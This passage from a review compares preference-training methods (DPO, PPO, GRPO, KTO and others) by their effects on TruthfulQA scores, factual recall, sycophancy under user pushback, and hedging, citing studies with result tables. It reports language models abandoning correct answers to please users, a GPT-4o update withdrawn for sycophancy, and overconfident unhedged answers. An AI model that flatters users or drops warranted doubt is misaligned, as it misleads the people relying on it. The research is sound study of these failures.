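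With newer base models, the ranking of the algorithms depends on the model. Karouzos and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, tested them on news articles, and measured how often a judge preferred the model's summary to a human one. This win rate measures general quality, not accuracy, but it tests the same claim about unfamiliar prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from Reddit posts to news articles by more than 45 points after DPO, 30 after KTO and 4 after GRPO, but rose by 15 after PPO. With Olmo 3 7B, DPO and KTO had the smallest drops, about 1 point each, while PPO's was 6.5. DPO's small drop on Olmo does not indicate success, because its win rate on Reddit posts was about 41%, no better than the base model's.

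### What TruthfulQA measures

Most of the other comparisons use TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories built by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. It measures how often a model, when asked about topics such as superstitions and conspiracy theories, repeats false beliefs that many people hold.

Researchers run the test in different forms, and the scores are not interchangeable. In the generation form, the model writes an answer and graders, usually trained classifiers, decide whether it is both truthful and informative. "I have no comment" would pass on truthfulness and fail on informativeness. In the simplest multiple-choice form, the model picks one of four or five options. A third form, called MC2, doesn't ask the model to choose or write anything. It takes the probabilities the model gives to a list of true and false answers and computes

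$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{\text{true}} P(\text{answer})}{\sum_{\text{true}} P(\text{answer}) + \sum_{\text{false}} P(\text{answer})}.$$

MC2 depends on confidence as well as on which answers the model favours. Suppose a model gives the true answers 60% of this total on 60 questions and 40% on another 40. Its average score is 52. If training only sharpens its probabilities, doubling every log-odds, the shares become 69% and 31% and the average rises to 53.8. The model favours the same answers as before, yet its score has gone up by almost two points. (If false answers had led on most questions, the same sharpening would have lowered the score.)

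Multiple-choice options can also reveal the answer. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) includes a question asking whether more people are alive today or have died in the past. Three of the four options are rewordings of the claim that the living outnumber the dead. Someone who knew nothing about the subject could answer correctly by choosing the odd one out.

A gain on TruthfulQA can therefore come from better test-taking, sharper probabilities or a more sceptical manner. Many of the questions are designed to elicit false beliefs, so a model that learns to answer "there is no evidence for that" will score well without having learned any new facts. This habit helps when a user repeats a myth, but it doesn't stop the model from inventing a birthplace when asked about a minor politician.

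One released model can score much higher than another on TruthfulQA without doing better on a test of knowledge. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models built on the same 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base. Meta's own chat version scored 88.0 on the generation form of TruthfulQA, while the SFT version of Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3, scored 56.6. On the MMLU exam questions, the chat version scored slightly lower, at 53.2 against 55.4.

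### DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO from three starting points

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared the contrastive objectives DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on Mistral-7B, using about 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained from an SFT model, from the base model and from Mistral's own instruction-tuned release. CPO (contrastive preference optimization) resembles ORPO because it drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT loss on the chosen answer. The table shows MC2 scores.

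| Starting model | SFT only | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 43.7 | 44.8 | 41.4 | 45.9 | 45.1 |
| Base model | 43.7 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| Instruction-tuned release | 49.5 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 63.9 |

With the same starting model, the best and worst preference methods differ by 3 to 5 points, while changing the starting model shifts a method's score by 19 to 26 points. The paper concludes that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods, but on this benchmark DPO scored highest when training started from the instruction-tuned model. IPO ranked last when training started from the SFT model and second or joint second with the other two, while CPO dropped from second place to last. A simple accuracy score on 817 questions has a standard error of nearly two points, so most of the gaps between neighbouring methods are too small to interpret.

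In the bottom row, KTO and IPO beat SFT by 17.5 points. Saeidi and colleagues present this as evidence that preference training works especially well on an instruction-tuned model, but some or all of the gap could be a loss from an extra round of SFT. The SFT model in that row is the instruction-tuned release after further SFT on UltraChat, a set of conversations written by GPT-3.5, and the paper gives no score for the release before that round.

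Skipping the SFT stage raised the MC2 score by 5 to 11 points, depending on the method. But DPO and IPO did poorly at conversation without SFT, so the models did not improve in general. MC2 can't measure that failure because it doesn't require models to write answers.

Knowledge, as measured by MMLU, changed much less. When training started from the SFT model, all four methods scored between 59.1 and 59.9, about a point below the starting model. When it started from the instruction-tuned model, they scored between 60.5 and 61.7, while the SFT comparison model scored 61.0.

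These runs used the same learning rate, one epoch and $\beta = 0.1$ for every method, without tuning each one separately. When *PORT* tuned each method separately, on school arithmetic, KTO came last. KTO's small lead over DPO in the other two studies is therefore weak evidence for a general advantage.

### PPO and DPO on the same preference data

Ivison and colleagues provide the best evidence on the relative size of data and algorithm effects. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model on each of five preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs and tuned both algorithms in pilot runs. The table gives scores on the generation form of TruthfulQA and on MMLU.

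| Preference data | TruthfulQA, DPO | TruthfulQA, PPO | MMLU, DPO | MMLU, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.2 | 54.2 | 55.3 | 55.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 58.5 | 55.8 | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 60.0 | 58.0 | 55.2 | 54.9 |
| Nectar | 68.1 | 60.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 69.3 | 71.5 | 55.3 | 56.0 |

Before preference training, the model scored 56.6 on TruthfulQA and 55.4 on MMLU. Changing the dataset moved the TruthfulQA score by up to 13 points with DPO and 17 with PPO. Changing the algorithm on a given dataset moved it by 3.4 points on average.

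PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on average, although it did better overall across the paper's eleven benchmarks. The Nectar dataset accounts for nearly two thirds of that gap, and PPO scored higher than DPO on UltraFeedback, the best dataset. Changing only the reward model can also reverse the ranking. With Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 71.4 on TruthfulQA, while PPO scored 69.6 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 72.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. PPO's results therefore reflect its whole training pipeline, and the better reward model raised its score by 3.2 points, more than the difference between PPO and DPO in either case.

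How judges' scores are turned into labels matters about as much. UltraFeedback includes GPT-4's overall score for each answer and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The DPO model reached 67.6 on TruthfulQA when Ivison and colleagues chose its training pairs by the overall score, and 69.3 when they used the average of the separate scores. The quality of the answers seemed less important. In subsets of 10,000 prompts, DPO scored 58.9 with answers from strong models and 60.5 with answers from weak ones. The choice of questions had a clearer effect. Training on 2,339 pairs built from questions with false premises raised the score to 60.8, while 10,000 pairs of general instructions raised it only to 58.4.

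More data, or more training, can have as large an effect as better data. DPO scored 56.2 with 60,908 StackExchange pairs and 67.4 with 500,000. Both runs made three passes through their data, so the larger one also made about eight times as many updates, and the gain could come from the extra data, the extra updates, or both. But on Nectar, tripling the number of pairs changed the score by only 0.1.

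MMLU scores barely changed across the 14 preference datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, ranging from 54.7 to 55.7, while TruthfulQA scores ranged from 54.7 to 69.3. They conclude that preference training on existing public data is better at teaching style and conversation than new facts. Lambert and colleagues' later results for Tülu 3 fit that conclusion, with DPO raising TruthfulQA by 12 points and lowering PopQA by 2.

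Another concern is that the original UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA. Ivison and colleagues used a version without them, but Saeidi and colleagues do not mention removing any. The leak may not matter much, because when Ivison and colleagues trained on the 811 leaked prompts alone, the score was 55.7, slightly lower than before training. But that run was very short, and the prompts could have a different effect as part of a larger set.

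### A fall in truthfulness on HH-RLHF

Li and colleagues reached the opposite result with HH-RLHF, one of the same datasets. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, it had raised the TruthfulQA score by 3.4 points with DPO and 1.4 with PPO. Li and colleagues trained three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and LLaMA-7B, on about 100,000 of its examples. They first ran SFT on the chosen answers for each model, then ran PPO and DPO separately from that checkpoint. On the simple multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and both algorithms, a relative drop that would take a score of 40% to 30%.

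The order of training explains some of the conflict. Li and colleagues found that SFT caused most of the loss in factual accuracy, before either preference algorithm was applied. The chosen answers in HH-RLHF are only the better of two replies from an early assistant, and SFT teaches a model to imitate them whether or not they are good. Tülu 2's SFT used a different and broader set of examples, and its training included the HH-RLHF answers only in preference comparisons.

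The test format probably contributed too. The models had to repeat the correct option in full, which is hard for models of this size. The smallest base model repeated one of the options only 91.8% of the time, and the paper's sample answer gives the number of one option followed by almost the exact text of another. A drop in the score might partly reflect poorer copying.

PPO and DPO had little opportunity to improve or worsen the result in the larger models, Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA-7B, because both ran at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-8}$. This is a twenty-fifth of the rate that Ivison and colleagues chose for DPO after their search. The similar effects of the two algorithms are therefore only weak evidence that their effects would remain similar with stronger training.

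### Recall of plain facts

A more recent experiment compares algorithms on knowledge more directly. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same roughly 7,500 user prompts and the same reward model for all three. DPO was trained on pairs of the model's own answers (on-policy data), whereas most comparisons train it on other models' answers.

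The researchers started from the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model and first gave each version a short round of SFT on answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained each version with and without reasoning before the answer, which makes eight comparisons. The table shows averages over all eight. The chat score combines three benchmarks in which a judge rates answers to open-ended requests. PopQA tests obscure facts, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU.

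| Training | Chat | PopQA | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.7 | 25.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.8 | 26.7 | 66.4 |
| SFT, then PPO | 31.2 | 27.1 | 67.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 35.5 | 26.5 | 68.7 |

GRPO improved chat scores by more than twice as many points as DPO, but the algorithms' PopQA scores ended within 0.6 points of one another. Judges evidently preferred the GRPO models' answers for reasons other than better factual recall.

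Individual runs varied more than the averages. For the Llama base model without reasoning, PPO raised the PopQA score from 26.4 to 29.6 and GRPO lowered it to 24.5. With Qwen under the same conditions, GRPO raised the score from 21.1 to 24.4 and PPO raised it only to 21.9. PopQA has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error cannot explain gaps this large. The choice of algorithm seems to have affected recall in these runs, but in opposite directions for the two models.

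The differences on MMLU-Redux are larger and favour GRPO, but some of the improvement only recovers accuracy lost during SFT. Qwen's instruction-tuned release originally scored 75.4. SFT without reasoning lowered this to 67.2, and DPO, PPO and GRPO then raised it to 68.5, 71.5 and 73.1. The same kind of SFT lowered the PopQA score of Llama's instruction-tuned release from 36.4 to 31.1, and none of the three algorithms raised it above 32.4. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, the answers used for SFT lowered accuracy by more than any of the preference algorithms could restore.

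SFT on 6,000 examples probably did not erase those facts. A model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it, and training can change how often that happens. In an extreme example, Bhaskar and colleagues applied DPO directly to the Llama base model, with a prompt to reason first. Its PopQA score rose from 20.7 to 35.3, close to the instruction-tuned release's 36.4, although the training used only a reward model's preferences among the model's own answers. In the same run, its MMLU-Redux score fell from 26.5 to 14.5, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score that low usually means the model has stopped giving its answers in the format the test requires.

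## Sycophancy when the preference data and the objective are varied separately

A model that recalls a fact correctly may still abandon it when a user objects. Unlike calibration and factual recall, this kind of sycophancy has been tested in one study that varied both the preference data and the objective from the same starting checkpoint. Blank and colleagues found that both affected sycophancy, and that the largest differences came from which models wrote the chosen and rejected answers.

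### Two turns and eleven kinds of pushback

In the study's two-turn test, a model answers an MMLU question correctly, and the user then raises one of eleven objections. These range from "Are you sure?" to "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong", and none names another answer. The model must then reply with a single letter. The test uses only questions that all 49 checkpoints could answer correctly. These make up 7% of MMLU's test questions and lean toward simpler subjects such as marketing and high-school psychology.

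The Olmo 3 model's rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO and stayed about the same after RLVR, at 33%. These rates are averages over eleven objections, whose effects varied widely. One objection made the SFT model switch on 65% of the questions and the DPO model on 92%, while another never made either model switch.

Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a specific wrong option. The SFT model switched its answer in 97.5% of cases and the DPO model in 96.7%, so this version of the test could hardly detect any increase from DPO. A low score on the main test also doesn't mean that a model resists pressure. The tiny model Qwen3-0.6B switched in only 0.6% of cases when the objection named no alternative, but in 59% when it named one.

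The main test also does not penalize a model for ignoring users who are right. The model always starts with the right answer, so one that ignored every objection would get a perfect score.

### The same objective with different teachers

Olmo 3's DPO data consist mostly of 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected and 125,000 from just two teachers, with Qwen3-32B writing every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. When Blank and colleagues trained on each set separately, the two-teacher set produced a sycophancy rate of 38.1% and GPT-4.1's selection 21.1%. (The paper's text gives 35% for the two-teacher set, but its table of results gives 38.1%.)

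The next experiment swapped the roles of the two Qwen models, so that the smaller one wrote the chosen answers. With the same prompts and objective, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below the model's starting rate.

The swap isn't a usable remedy, because it lowered accuracy on the full MMLU test from 57.7% to 39.3%, and the model still chose the user's option 82% of the time when that option was wrong. Part of the accuracy drop comes from wordy replies that hit the length limit before giving a letter, a habit the model learned from its weak teacher, but only half of the readable answers were right.

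The form of DPO's loss suggests why the teachers matter. If model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one, DPO is in effect learning to tell two authors apart. The reward that does this best is

$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y|x)}{p_R(y|x)},$$

which measures how much more likely $C$ is than $R$ to write a given answer. An answer earns a high reward if it is typical of $C$ and untypical of $R$, even if $C$ itself rarely writes it. Blank and colleagues reasoned that the same should hold for a habit like giving in to users. If $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the teachers' own sycophancy rates, then $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ should predict the rate of the model trained on their answers.

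To test this, they trained 15 models on answers from nine teachers in three families. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the results ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows some of the pairs.

| Chosen / rejected teacher | Chosen teacher's rate | Rejected teacher's rate | $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B / 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B / 0.6B | 5.3% | 0.6% | 2.2 | 36.5% |
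| Llama 3 8B / 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B / 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 14B / 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B / 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 1B / 8B | 24.2% | 44.9% | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B / 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The contrast between the teachers matters more than the chosen teacher's own behavior. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gives in 45% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 5%, yet the student trained to prefer Qwen3-14B over a much smaller Qwen model was the more sycophantic of the two students. It gave in 36.5% of the time, far more often than either of its teachers.

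But the student might be learning from the teachers' difference in general ability, not their difference in sycophancy, and becoming sycophantic as a by-product. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, so learning to prefer Qwen3-14B's answers should have slightly lowered the student's sycophancy rate. Instead the rate nearly doubled, from 12.5% to 24.5%. In most of these pairs the larger teacher is also more sycophantic, and the ratio of the teachers' sizes fits the paper's results about as well as the ratio of their sycophancy rates, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8.

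The OLMo 2 teachers help to distinguish these explanations because the smaller model is the more sycophantic of the two. The student trained to prefer the smaller model's answers ended up 6 points more sycophantic than the student trained to prefer the larger model's. This favours Blank and colleagues' explanation, but the comparison rests on two training runs. On either explanation, the differences in the table come from the data, since every student was trained with DPO.

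DPO doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Tülu 3's official DPO stage lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, but also more than doubled the model's confident errors on trivia. Blank and colleagues then kept Tülu 3's prompts but used Qwen3-32B to write new chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B to write new rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the sycophancy rate to 27.0%, and DPO on Olmo 3's preference data raised it to 28.6%.

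The result again depends on the kind of pushback. When the user named a wrong option, Tülu 3's sycophancy rate fell from 71% after SFT to about 60% with all three sets of preference data. The new answers made the model more likely to back down when a user only objected, but no more likely to accept a specific false answer.

### The same data with different objectives

In the other half of the comparison, Blank and colleagues kept Olmo 3's preference data and changed the objective. Besides the methods already described, they used two forms of APO (anchored preference optimization), a relative of DPO that controls whether the chosen answer becomes more or less probable. APO-Zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-Down lowers both, but the rejected one more. The table's last column gives the share of second replies, over all 17 objections,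 that contained no readable answer.

| Training after the SFT checkpoint | Sycophantic agreement | No readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6.1% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 10.7% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 13.9% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7.4% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 48.9% |

SFT on the chosen answers raised sycophancy 46% as much as DPO did. Imitating the chosen answers was therefore enough to increase sycophancy, but contrasting them with the rejected answers added another 10 points. The six other contrastive objectives all raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO.

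The ranking among them is much less reliable. Blank and colleagues chose settings within the recommended range for each method, and didn't match how far each model moved from the reference model. ORPO's learning rate was eight times DPO's, which could account for its higher score. IPO's settings include a weight for an SFT term, so it may differ from the standard form. APO-Down seems to have damaged the model, which repeated its correct first answer on only 55% of the questions. APO-Down's rate covers only the replies that the researchers could read.

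ORPO's SFT term gave a theoretical reason to expect less overconfidence than with DPO, but it evidently did not keep the model from abandoning correct answers. The comparison doesn't include PPO or GRPO, so it can't show whether on-policy reinforcement learning on the same preferences would have done better. All the trained models also had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covers only one kind of sycophancy, changing a multiple-choice answer under pressure.

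A second comparison of SFT and DPO on identical pairs had a different result. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to express the opinions of 13 groups of Americans, such as Republicans or people with low incomes. In each pair, the chosen reply argued for the group's most common answer to a survey question, and the rejected one argued for another answer. The four models and 13 groups gave 52 matched comparisons of SFT and DPO.

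SFT changed the models' manner much more than DPO did. In all 52 cases, SFT made replies to people describing a personal conflict more direct, by more than a point on a five-point scale, while DPO changed their directness little. On tests with a factual answer, including one in which the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", neither objective consistently produced more sycophancy than the other.

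SFT ran at twice DPO's learning rate, and each model was trained only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, DPO showed no penalty on the factual tests, which fits Blank and colleagues' results. GPT-OSS-120B wrote both the chosen and the rejected replies in Zhao and colleagues' data, so there was no gap between teachers for DPO to exaggerate. This may explain the lack of a penalty, but neither study tested it directly.

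The labels again had a separate effect. Zhao and colleagues measured how warmly the models affirmed Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. DPO on Republicans' opinions made all four models less affirming, while DPO on Democrats' opinions about the same questions made three of them more affirming. Zhao and colleagues note that these shifts may reflect the moral views in the data as much as a tendency to please the user.

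### Why filtering the data failed

Blank and colleagues searched Olmo 3's preference data for a small number of bad examples that could explain its sycophancy, and that developers could then delete, but found almost none. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs are conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. In those 11, both answers comply with the user's request, and the chosen one is only better written.

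The labels also don't reward agreement in general. Blank and colleagues had another model, Sonnet 5, rate how strongly each answer endorses the user's view, without telling it which answer was chosen. About 6% of the chosen answers expressed agreement, as did about 6% of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed the user's belief, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time if the belief was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. A developer checking these data by hand would probably have concluded that a model trained on them would learn to correct its users.

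Blank and colleagues then tried two automatic filters. The first calculates how DPO changed the model's internal activations on the pushback questions, then removes the training pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differ in the direction closest to that change. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Here, removing as many as 60,000 made little difference.

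The second method scores each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. If high-scoring pairs were the main source of sycophancy, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs should have produced a much more sycophantic model than training on 25,000 random ones. There was no difference with Olmo 3's own training settings, and the difference was less than 3 points with more aggressive settings.

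Both filters might have failed because they selected for the wrong feature, so training on random subsets gives more direct evidence. DPO on 10,000 random pairs from the two-teacher set raised the sycophancy rate only to 14.3%. The rate reached 27.3% with 50,000 pairs and 31.1% with 75,000, about the same as the official DPO model. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so deleting 60,000 of the 260,000 leaves more than enough to produce the full effect.

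As a remedy, Blank and colleagues suggest drawing chosen and rejected answers from models with similar sycophancy rates. A judge that picks from a large pool of models does this approximately, which could explain why the pairs GPT-4.1 selected had a smaller effect. However, the researchers have not tested this by training on answers from deliberately matched models.

### How the reward's tilt sets the direction

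Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for when optimization makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the optimum that PPO-based RLHF and DPO share, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief. Each possible answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it. If the reference model agrees with probability $p$, the odds of agreement at the optimum are

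$$\frac{P^*(\text{agree})}{P^*(\text{correct})} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. Optimization increases sycophancy on this prompt if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$ and reduces it if $m_1$ is smaller.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time and $\beta = 0.5$. With the same algorithm and settings, agreement rises to 54% if the reward is 0.5 higher for every agreeing answer than for every correction, and falls to 14% if it is 0.5 higher for every correction. The reference model also matters, because if it agrees only 1% of the time, the reward that favours agreement raises that to no more than 2.7%.

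Even with a fixed reward, the strength of optimization can determine whether sycophancy rises or falls. Weak optimization favors the kind of answer with the higher average reward, but under strong optimization, a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction. For example, if every agreeing answer receives a reward of 1, while one in twenty corrections receives 3 and the rest receive 0, a reference model that agrees half the time would agree 58% of the time after training at $\beta = 1$, but only 26% at $\beta = 0.5$, where optimization is stronger.

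The bias in the reward comes from the judges. With plentiful labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing and corrective answers equals the average log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing one. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if nine tenths of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time and the rest win only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons. The average log-odds are slightly negative, so the learned reward favours correction under weak optimization.

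Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models trained on human preferences score agreement with the user above accuracy. They took questions from sources such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's mistaken guess or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. The supportive replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

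They then sampled several answers from a separate SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on prompts with a tilt toward agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. This test involves no training. The researchers also found more sycophancy in a PPO-trained version of the SFT model, but this was a weaker test because they used a ready-made public model.

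The estimate of 30% to 40% is also uncertain, because the instruction to be supportive may have changed the replies' tone as well as their content, and reward models may score assertive wording higher regardless of content. The three reward models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might separate tone from accuracy better.

In Blank and colleagues' data, sycophancy rose even though the judges did not reward agreement. This complicates the simplest version of this account, in which judges reward agreement and the model learns to agree. The formula is still consistent with the result, because it concerns the reward on the prompt that a user actually sends. DPO's implicit reward could favor giving in on that prompt even if no training pair had compared giving in with standing firm. In that case, a developer couldn't predict the bias by counting how often the chosen answers agree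 with the user.

The formula also suggests a correction. Subtracting $\beta\ln(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of agreeing answers, wherever that quantity is positive, leaves agreement with false beliefs exactly as common as before training. The correction in the first example above would be 0.5. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other policy meeting this condition is closer to the ordinary optimum, but they did not train a model this way. The method would need a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

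### Human preferences and the instructions given to AI judges

The view that human judges cause sycophancy comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, 2023). According to Shapira and colleagues, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

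*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, found a weaker and less uniform pattern. It used a language model to grade how far the answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote between two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a newer collection from five countries.

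Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which is not sycophancy. The datasets diverged when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment judges slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Human feedback can therefore be biased toward sycophancy, but how strongly depends on whom developers ask and about what. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these labels, and the Olmo 3 results suggest that an audit alone may not reliably predict a model's behaviour.

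They trained Llama 3.2 3B with AI feedback in 40 GRPO runs of 1,000 steps each, which differed only in the instructions given to the judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write two grading rubrics for each, one emphasising the value and one favouring its opposite. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

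Afterwards the researchers counted how often each model agreed with a claim that needed correcting. The average rate was 39.9% with the emphasised values, 36.9% with their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the two kinds of rubric had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points.

Each rate comes from about 3,300 test prompts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±1.6 points. This excludes variation between training runs, which can't be measured with one run per rubric. Most of the gaps for single values are small relative to this uncertainty, so individual runs are weak evidence. The emphasised rubric produced more sycophancy for all 20 values, and this consistency is more persuasive than the individual gaps.

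However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had chosen those values because an automated judge applying them tended to prefer sycophantic answers. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The same GRPO procedure could therefore raise or lower sycophancy depending on the values, and the average gap is weak evidence of how much an ordinary rubric would change it.

Preference optimization can also reduce sycophancy when the labels are designed for it. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, where a model may side with the user against everyone else involved. For each conflict, a language model listed the people affected and judged whether each would accept a given answer. They used answers acceptable to everyone as the chosen responses and answers that anyone would reject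 as the rejected responses. They trained the model using DPO with an SFT term.

When users said that they intended to harm someone, training on these pairs reduced the rate at which models endorsed the plan from 34.4% to 3.4%. Both rates exclude neutral replies. The original Qwen3-8B took a clear position in only 16% of its replies, compared with 86% after training, so part of the improvement comes from the model criticising plans on which it was previously neutral. For comparison, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used ordinary DPO with labels that favoured neutral replies. That model took a clear position in 0.6% of cases and often still validated the user's feelings.

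In a set of personal disputes from Reddit, the trained model excused 34.1% of the users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, down from 75.0%. But it also more often blamed users who had done nothing wrong. A model can become biased against agreeing with users, and a test that counts only excessive agreement would miss this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and then withdrew because the model had become too sycophantic. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the problem to giving users' short-term feedback too much weight in post-training. This fits the idea that a reward that favors sycophantic answers makes a model sycophantic once the model is optimized strongly enough for it.

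It is weak evidence about algorithms, though. OpenAI's explanation concerns the reward signal and its weight, and the company did not publish a matched model trained with a different objective on the same feedback, or with the same objective on different feedback. Without such a comparison, nobody outside the company can tell whether another objective, such as DPO, would have avoided the problem.

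The text a product adds to the prompt also affects how a deployed model responds to users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question. Without any further training, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 points.

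## What reward models and raters favour in hedging and stated confidence

Preference training can also change how a model expresses doubt. If raters or reward models score a plain answer above the same answer with "I think" in front, optimization should remove the hedge whether or not the answer is right. Most audits of preference data, AI judges and reward models have found such a bias. It is less clear how much of tuned models' overconfidence this bias explains, and whether the algorithm adds to that overconfidence.

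### How often tuned models express doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 MMLU questions to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the prompt didn't mention confidence, only 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. Prompts that asked for such expressions raised the share to 65%, but most of the models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Answers with wording like "I'm certain" were right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with doubtful wording, so the models' hedges were somewhat informative.

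*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found the same pattern in newer work. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56, because three quarters of the wrong answers were not hedged. Some questions left out necessary context, such as whom they were about. The models attempted 471 of these and mentioned the gap or stated what they had assumed in only 27 cases.

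Users take a missing hedge as a sign of confidence. Zhou and colleagues showed people only the opening words of an AI's answer to an obscure geography question and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those with openings that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

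### Raters and AI judges

To find out where this reluctance comes from, Zhou and colleagues compared base, SFT and RLHF models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and base and chat versions of Llama 2. The base and SFT models used hedged wording more often than confident wording, and the RLHF models did the reverse. In four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, hedged wording appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, and in direct comparisons it won 9% less often than plain wording. Confident wording was also slightly more common in rejected answers.

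This is weak evidence of a bias against hedging itself. The counts don't control for correctness, so hedged answers may lose because they are more often wrong. One of the four datasets is also synthetic.

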